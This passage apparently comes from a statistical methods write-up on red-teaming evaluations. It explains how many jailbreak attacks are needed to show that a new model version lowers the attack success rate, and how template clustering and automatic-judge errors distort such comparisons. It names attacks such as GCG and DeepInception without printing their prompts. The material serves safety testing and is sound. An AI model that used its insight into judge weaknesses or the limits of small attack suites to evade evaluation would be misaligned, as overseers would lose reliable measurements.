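Zero successful attacks is also a common result when the true ASR is high enough to matter. A version with a true ASR of 2% stops all of 50 attacks 36% of the time, and one with an ASR of 1% does so 61% of the time. Even when only the new version stops every attack, at least six attacks in a large suite must succeed against the old version for the difference to be significant under Fisher's test.

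Whether a measured success rate is zero also depends on the judge. Using one automatic judge, Nguyen and colleagues recorded no successes in 150 requests with the DeepInception attack, while another judge counted 56 for the same method.

### How far a clean sheet should shift belief

Kaur calculates how much a test with no harmful replies should change an evaluator's beliefs about a model's harm rate. The calculation compares two hypotheses, for example that the rate is 0.1% and that it is 0.05%. The probability of seeing no harmful replies to 520 prompts is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 (59.4/77.1). An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

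The same result, no harmful replies in 520 prompts, is strong evidence for the lower rate when harm is more common. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. Even one harmful reply in 520 would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five. Kaur describes a ratio of 0.1 as an order-of-magnitude update. To reach it with no harmful replies, an evaluator needs 458 prompts to compare a rate of 1% with half that rate, and 4,602 to compare 0.1% with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful reply would not halve its odds.

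This argument applies to two possible rates for one model, not to a comparison of two versions. It also depends on the prompts being nearly independent. If prompts resemble one another, a result of zero successful attacks is more likely at any given rate, so it is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

Kaur's audit of eight suites does compare two models, with an unpaired, one-sided test. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur gives the power of four suites, and the last column here shows how often a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass each one without a harmful reply:

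| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect 1% to 0.5% | Clean sheet at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power. But seven have at least 299 prompts, the number Kaur requires to rule out a 1% success rate in a single model. With that many prompts, a model with a 1% rate has less than a 5% chance of showing no successful attacks. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% by the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. A suite can therefore be large enough to put a useful limit on one version's ASR but far too small to show that the next version halved it.

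The audit covers only benchmark size, at harm rates that Kaur assumed. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures resistance to attack. The power figures also understate the power available to a developer who runs the same prompts on both versions. If no attack that failed on the old version succeeds on the new one, a one-sided paired test needs about 1,230 prompts to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, so a suite of 2,100 would be large enough.

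### Changing what the test measures

**Stronger attacks** raise the ASR on both versions. If they lift the rates from 2% and 1% to 40% and 20%, the number of attacks needed for an unpaired comparison falls from 2,316 to 79. The result then applies to the stronger attacks, and the new version may not have improved by the same proportion against the weaker ones.

Kaur shows that even a strong attack procedure provides no evidence if it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign makes the unsafe hypothesis nine times less likely relative to the safe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. These rates are illustrative. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against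 one version and 85% against the other, detecting the difference would still take 683 attempts per version, so a developer should look for attacks whose success rates can differ substantially between versions.

**Graded harm scores** keep information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful, so a fall from 0.5 to 0 does not change the count. *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis* lists the same problem, converting continuous measurements to yes-or-no outcomes, among the main weaknesses in how drug trials report harm.

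The sample-size formula still works if the variances of the scores replace p(1 − p) and the drop in the mean score replaces δ. Suppose that, against the old version, 6% of attacks score 0.25, 4% score 0.5, 1% score 0.75, 1% score 1 and the rest score zero. The ASR is 2% and the mean score is 0.0525. If the new version halves the share at every level above zero, an unpaired comparison of mean scores needs about 460 attacks per version instead of 2,316.

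Graded scores can also make the test less sensitive. If the new version turns half of the replies at the two highest levels into full refusals and leaves the mild replies unchanged, the ASR still falls from 2% to 1%. But the mild replies add noise to the mean scores, and comparing those means takes about 4,740 attacks. There seems to be no published measurement of which pattern is more typical of attacks on language models, so a developer would need to check old results before switching to graded scores.

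The mean score also measures something different from the ASR. Four replies scored 0.25 count as much as one scored 1, which may make no sense if the mild replies contain nothing an attacker could use. A developer who uses the mean score has to decide beforehand that partial compliance matters and that the steps on the judge's scale are reasonable weights.

If a developer tries each attack several times and averages the results, the average still measures the attack success rate (ASR). Counting an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds makes successes much more common, but it measures how vulnerable the model is to repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found no widely adopted names for these different rates.

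Angell and colleagues sent 313 plain harmful requests to five open models. When each model replied once to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered five requests harmfully (1.6%) and Olmo-3-7B answered one (0.3%), too few to rank the models. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the order can depend on the number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. With so many attempts, even a very low false positive rate in the judge could produce many of the recorded successes.

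Some newer methods can estimate each request's probability of a harmful reply without observing enough successes to count. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. This reduces the attempts needed per request, but a test still needs distinct attacks. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

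The ASR is the average of these probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest ones to forecast behaviour that a small test would miss, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this as forecasting how risk grows at the scale of real use. One measure can improve when the other does not, and some improvements leave both almost unchanged. If 2% of attacks always work against both versions and the chance of success for the rest falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the typical attack becomes a hundred times less likely to succeed, but the ASR stays close to 2% and the highest probabilities do not change.

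## Related attacks and judging errors

The sample-size formulas assume that attacks are independent and that every verdict is correct. Many suites contain rephrased versions of a few goals or reuse a few templates, so their attacks tend to succeed or fail together. This makes the measured drop less certain than the formulas suggest. Every judge also gets some verdicts wrong, and these errors can make a real drop look smaller, hide it or create the appearance of a drop that does not exist.

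### Attacks that share a template

Kaur notes that benchmark prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. For *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a set of attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents from 235 scenario families. A program turned the families into 1,016 cases, most of which appear as both a multiple-choice and a free-form question, giving 1,891 test items, or about eight per family.

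Statisticians call such a family a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same cluster. It is 0 if attacks from one template are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

If one outcome has variance v, the sum of m independent outcomes has variance m × v. In a cluster, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attacks adds another ICC × v. Dividing the total by m × v gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

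design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Suppose a suite has 200 attacks, ten from each of 20 templates, and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 attacks carry as much information as 200/2.8, or about 71, independent ones. An unpaired test that ignored the templates would have a false alarm rate of about 24% instead of 5%. Detecting the fall from 40% to 30% would take about 990 attacks per version instead of 354.

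Writing more variants of the same templates helps only up to a point. As m grows, the effective number of attacks approaches the number of templates divided by the ICC, which is 20/0.2 = 100 here. (Repeated attempts at one attack also form a cluster and have the same kind of ceiling.)

The ICC can be much higher than 0.2. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The ICC averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so the design effect was about 40 and the test gave as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

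A developer can also estimate how redundant a set of attacks is before running any of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists the basic techniques in each jailbreak, ignores those that every jailbreak shares, and measures the overlap between the remaining lists. It then uses the overlaps in place of correlations to calculate an effective sample size. This is useful for spotting near-duplicates, but attacks that use similar techniques don't necessarily have correlated outcomes.

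### Which correlation matters in a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the relevant ICC is the ICC of the attack-by-attack differences. If some templates are much more effective than others but the new version weakens them all equally, the variation in effectiveness cancels out when one version's outcomes are subtracted from the other's. The ICC of the differences can then be near zero even when the ICC of each version's outcomes is high.

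A fix aimed at particular templates has the opposite effect. Suppose two of the 20 templates always worked against the old version and never work against the new one, while the outcomes of the other 180 attacks don't change. The ASR falls by 10 points, with 20 fixes and no breaks, and the exact McNemar test gives a P value of about 2 in a million. But all the attacks from a given template changed in the same way, so the ICC of the differences is 1 and the suite contains only 20 independent results. Testing templates instead of attacks, with two improved and none worse, gives P = 0.5.

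Less extreme clustering also raises the required sample size. If the new version lowers the ASR by 40 points on a quarter of the templates and leaves the rest unchanged, the average drop is still 10 points. With ten attacks per template and a correlation ρ of 0.5 between the versions, the ICC of the differences is 0.13. The design effect is then 2.2, which raises the paired requirement from 177 attacks to about 390. If the claim is about techniques in general, the improvement from blocking a whole jailbreak technique can therefore be harder to confirm than the number of blocked attacks suggests.

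### Clustered standard errors

After the test, the developer can account for related attacks without estimating the ICC separately. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the average drop from each attack's difference.
2. Add up the results within each template and square each template's total.
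3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of attacks.

In the example with two blocked templates, the deviations from the mean drop add up to 10 × 0.9 = 9 for each blocked template and 10 × (−0.1) = −1 for each of the others. The squares of these totals add up to 2 × 81 + 18 × 1 = 180, so the clustered standard error is √180/200, or 6.7 points, compared with 2.1 points from the ordinary paired formula. The drop of 10 points is only 1.5 clustered standard errors from zero, which is not significant.

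Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times as large. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. MGSM has each question in ten languages, so its design effect implies an ICC of about 0.28. A suite that rewords each attack ten times might have a similar ICC for each model version's outcomes, though we could infer little from that about the differences between model versions.

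Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied this with GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test with many variants of each question, generated from a template. When 100 problems came from ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the target score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%, and to 97% with 50 templates. Even a clustered interval is therefore likely to be too narrow when a developer has only about ten templates.

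Kotawala applied the design effect to his nine pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, treating the test's 14 subjects as clusters. The number of unresolved pairs, which have too few questions for 80% power to detect the observed difference, rose from four to six. The median ICC of the differences was 0.001 and the largest was 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the largest gives a design effect of 31.5.

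That was the pair whose requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621. Adding questions on the same 14 subjects could never meet it, because 14 subjects can provide the equivalent of at most 14/0.036, or about 390, independent questions. Two more subjects of the same size would be enough.

The answer also depends on how the analyst defines a cluster. Kotawala found four unresolved pairs with random clusters, five when he split each subject in two, and all nine when he grouped the questions by difficulty. The last result is the least convincing, because a test's designer normally fixes the mix of easy and hard questions instead of leaving it to chance. When Qiu grouped MATH-500 problems by subject and level, the ICC was 0.40, but the ordinary intervals worked well once every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels. In an attack suite with fixed harm categories, the clusters should therefore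 be the templates or goals within each category.

### More templates or more variants

Qiu measured how much the choice of sources matters by drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points with 100 templates (one problem from each), 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with ten. The ICC was about 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

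On SWE-bench Verified, which takes programming tasks from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project were less alike, with an ICC of only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. All these results describe the score of a single model, so a developer cannot use them as the ICC of the differences between two versions.

The table shows how many templates the main case needs in a paired comparison with ρ = 0.5, depending on that ICC:

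| Attacks per template | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 177 | 177 |
| 2 | 93 | 107 | 151 |
| 5 | 43 | 64 | 135 |
| 10 | 26 | 50 | 130 |
| 20 | 18 | 43 | 127 |

At an ICC of 0.7, adding variants barely helps. Going from two to 20 attacks per template multiplies the runs by more than eight and reduces the number of templates needed by only 24. At an ICC of 0.05, the same change cuts the number of templates from 93 to 18, though 18 is too few for a reliable standard error.

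For a fixed number of attacks, new templates are always at least as informative as new variants. Variants are worthwhile only because they cost less. The best number per template is:

m = √[(cost of a template/cost of a variant) × (1 − ICC)/ICC]

If a new template costs as much as 20 variants, the best number of variants per template is about 19 at an ICC of 0.05, nine at 0.2 and three at 0.7. A developer who expects the update to block particular techniques should add templates, because the differences will have a high ICC. If the update is likely to affect all techniques about equally, adding cheap variants is a reasonable way to enlarge the suite.

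A developer can estimate the ICC from attack-by-attack results for two earlier versions. Dividing the clustered variance of the drop by the ordinary paired variance gives the design effect. Subtracting 1 from the design effect and dividing by m − 1 gives the ICC. Qiu recommends using at least 15 sources for this estimate. With only six, his predictions of how much clustering would widen the spread of scores had errors ranging from −38% to +20%.

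### A judge that errs equally on both versions

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful attacks that it counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is the true ASR (not the significance level, which often has the same symbol), Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as:

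expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true ASR of 40% becomes 0.36 + 0.06, or 42%, and a true ASR of 30% becomes 0.27 + 0.07, or 34%. The drop of 10 points has shrunk to 8. In general, a judge with the same error rates on both versions multiplies the drop by TPR − FPR. The unpaired requirement becomes:

n per version = 7.85 × (0.2436 + 0.2244)/0.08² = 574

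Paired comparisons suffer more, because random errors also lower ρ. If the judge errs independently on the two replies to an attack, the covariance between the verdicts shrinks by the square of TPR − FPR. The table starts from a true ρ of 0.5:

| TPR | FPR | Measured drop | Measured ρ | Separate attacks, per version | Shared attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 points | 0.50 | 354 | 177 |
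| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9 points | 0.40 | 446 | 270 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 points | 0.31 | 574 | 398 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 points | 0.17 | 1,051 | 875 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 points | 0.02 | 9,772 | 9,596 |

A judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 raises the sample size needed for an unpaired comparison by about 60% and more than doubles the size needed for a paired one. The paired increase is smaller if the wording of an attack misleads the judge in the same way on both replies, because the two errors then cancel. If a developer takes ρ from earlier results with the same judge, that value already includes the correlation lost to judging errors, but the developer still has to plan for the smaller measured drop.

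The last row is plausible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges on 6,442 replies with human-checked labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. One reason is that attacks can produce garbled replies unlike the harmful text used to train judges. Other studies found much better judges, so a developer needs to measure a judge's accuracy on the replies that the suite produces.

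False positives increase the required sample size most when attacks rarely succeed, because almost every reply is then a failed attack that the judge could mistake for a success. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, an unpaired test needs 2,316 attacks per version with a perfect judge, but about 4,520 with a judge that has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. If the FPR is 0.1, it needs about 24,400.

### A judge that errs more on one version

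Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge's error rates differ between two systems. Both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected measured ASR is 60% for the first and 46% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The measured ASR is higher for the first system because more of the judge's errors there are false positives.

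If the first system were the old version and the second the new one, the developer would see a drop of 14 points that does not exist. The usual formula shows how many attacks it takes to find this false drop with 80% power:

n per version = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2484)/0.14² = 196

The test would report a significant difference about 29% of the time with 50 attacks per version, 80% with 196, and more than 99% with 500. A larger suite makes the wrong conclusion more likely because it reduces only random error.

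A bias can also hide a real improvement. In the main case with a TPR of 0.9, the measured drop would disappear if the FPR rose from 10% on the old version to about 21% on the new one.

A new version can change the judge's error rates just by wording its refusals differently. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count a refusal without such a phrase as a successful attack. A judge that reacts to dangerous topics may flag a refusal that explains why the model won't discuss bombs, but pass a short refusal that doesn't mention them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones. This error was rare on other models.

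In the same study, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

A judge that overstates ASRs can either understate or overstate the difference between two of them. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that process audio, people checked 500 of the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 of 314 safe replies as unsafe and missed three of 186 unsafe ones. The study concludes that its ASRs are upper bounds and that it has, if anything, underestimated the defence's benefit. The second conclusion would follow if the error rates were the same with and without the defence, since the measured drop would then be about 85% of the true one. But if the judge flagged a smaller share of safe replies when the defence was on, the measured benefit could be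 too large. Checking this would require separate error rates for the two conditions.

### Eight judges on the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight automatic judges on identical replies. They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string of characters. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies and counted 48 successes. The "criteria" in the last four rows are explicit instructions about what counts as harmful:

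| Judge | Llama-2 ASR | Llama-3 ASR | Missed successes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
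| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The human labels show little difference between the models (P = 0.66), and six of the eight judges put them within one point of each other. Of the other two, OpenAI Moderation rates Llama-3 as more vulnerable, and the difference remains significant after a correction for multiple tests (P = 0.03). The HarmBench classifier rates Llama-2 as more vulnerable, but that difference is significant only before the correction (P = 0.03).

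Both gaps come from unequal error rates. The counts imply that the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of Llama-2's 22 successes but only 10 of Llama-3's 26. Most of the successes it missed were replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 11 of Llama-2's replies and 34 of Llama-3's. The phrase search identified 32 of those 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation scored the reply without the request, so mentioning a weapon was apparently enough to get a reply flagged.

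Some disagreements between judges and human labels reflect different definitions of success. The human labels required a fake news story to be plausible enough to cause harm, while some judges count any reply that does not refuse. The ASR also depends on the scoring threshold. On the 1–5 scale, it is 4.6% if scores of 3 or more count as successes and 1.3% if only a score of 5 does.

The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth. They suggest reporting comparisons under more than one judge. This can reveal a result that depends on the choice of judge, but judges with the same bias would agree on a wrong result. Large differences are less likely to be caused by judging errors. When the researchers tried an attack that disables a model's refusals directly, its success rate was 58 to 91 points higher than GCG's under every judge.

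### Correcting verdicts with human labels

Asking the same judge several times does little to correct its errors, because it tends to repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from language models on VerifyBench and found that the ten carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The developer can estimate the judge's error rates separately for each version by having people label a random sample of that version's replies. The labellers should not know which version produced a reply or what the judge decided. The annotators for *SARSteer* worked this way. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards that verdict.

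The developer can then solve the equation for the expected ASR to recover the true rate. The result is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for one system and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the other. Both are 50%, so the false drop disappears.

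The correction removes bias but does not restore lost power. Even if the developer knew the error rates exactly, dividing by TPR − FPR would increase the standard error by the same factor as the estimated drop, so the main case would still need 574 attacks per version with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply when TPR − FPR is small.

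Estimating the error rates adds more uncertainty. If m₁ of the human-labelled replies are true successes and m₀ are true failures, the variance of the corrected ASR is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]/(TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the measured ASR from n attacks. Suppose the developer has 574 judged attacks per version and labels another 200 replies from each. The standard error of the corrected drop is 5.2 points instead of 3.6, and power falls from 80% to about 49%. With fewer than 221 labels per version, power would stay below 80% however many replies the judge scored. If people labelled every reply without mistakes, 354 replies per version would be enough for 80% power.

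Correcting for a judge's errors with too few labels can produce wide intervals or impossible rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two conditions of an interactive test, using 48 labelled replies from each to correct for the judge's errors. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of its judge's error rates on a film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

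Another method, PPI++, makes better use of the labels because it also counts them as direct evidence about the ASR:

corrected ASR = human ASR on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's ASR on the other replies − judge's ASR on the labelled ones)

The analyst chooses the weight λ to minimise the variance, and its value depends on how well the judge agrees with people. With the same judge, the main case then needs about 200 labelled replies per version and 480 others that only the judge scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that PPI++ needs labels from the model under test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen method can reuse one set of labels across models if the judge's error rates are the same on each. That assumption is risky for two versions that refuse differently.

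In a paired comparison, the developer can label both versions' replies to the same randomly chosen attacks and apply PPI++ to the differences. This corrects the estimated drop directly and keeps the benefit of pairing.

A bootstrap can account for both judging errors and related attacks in one interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper raised similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled 82 whole papers, drew new error rates for the judge from the range that the human labels allowed, and recalculated the corrected rate. For attacks, the developer would resample whole templates, keep both versions' results for each attack together, and draw the judge's error rates separately for each version. The review study had no labels for pairs of human reviews, so it had to assume that the judge was as accurate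 on those pairs as on pairs involving AI reviews. A developer who labels replies from both versions does not have to assume that the judge is equally accurate on both.
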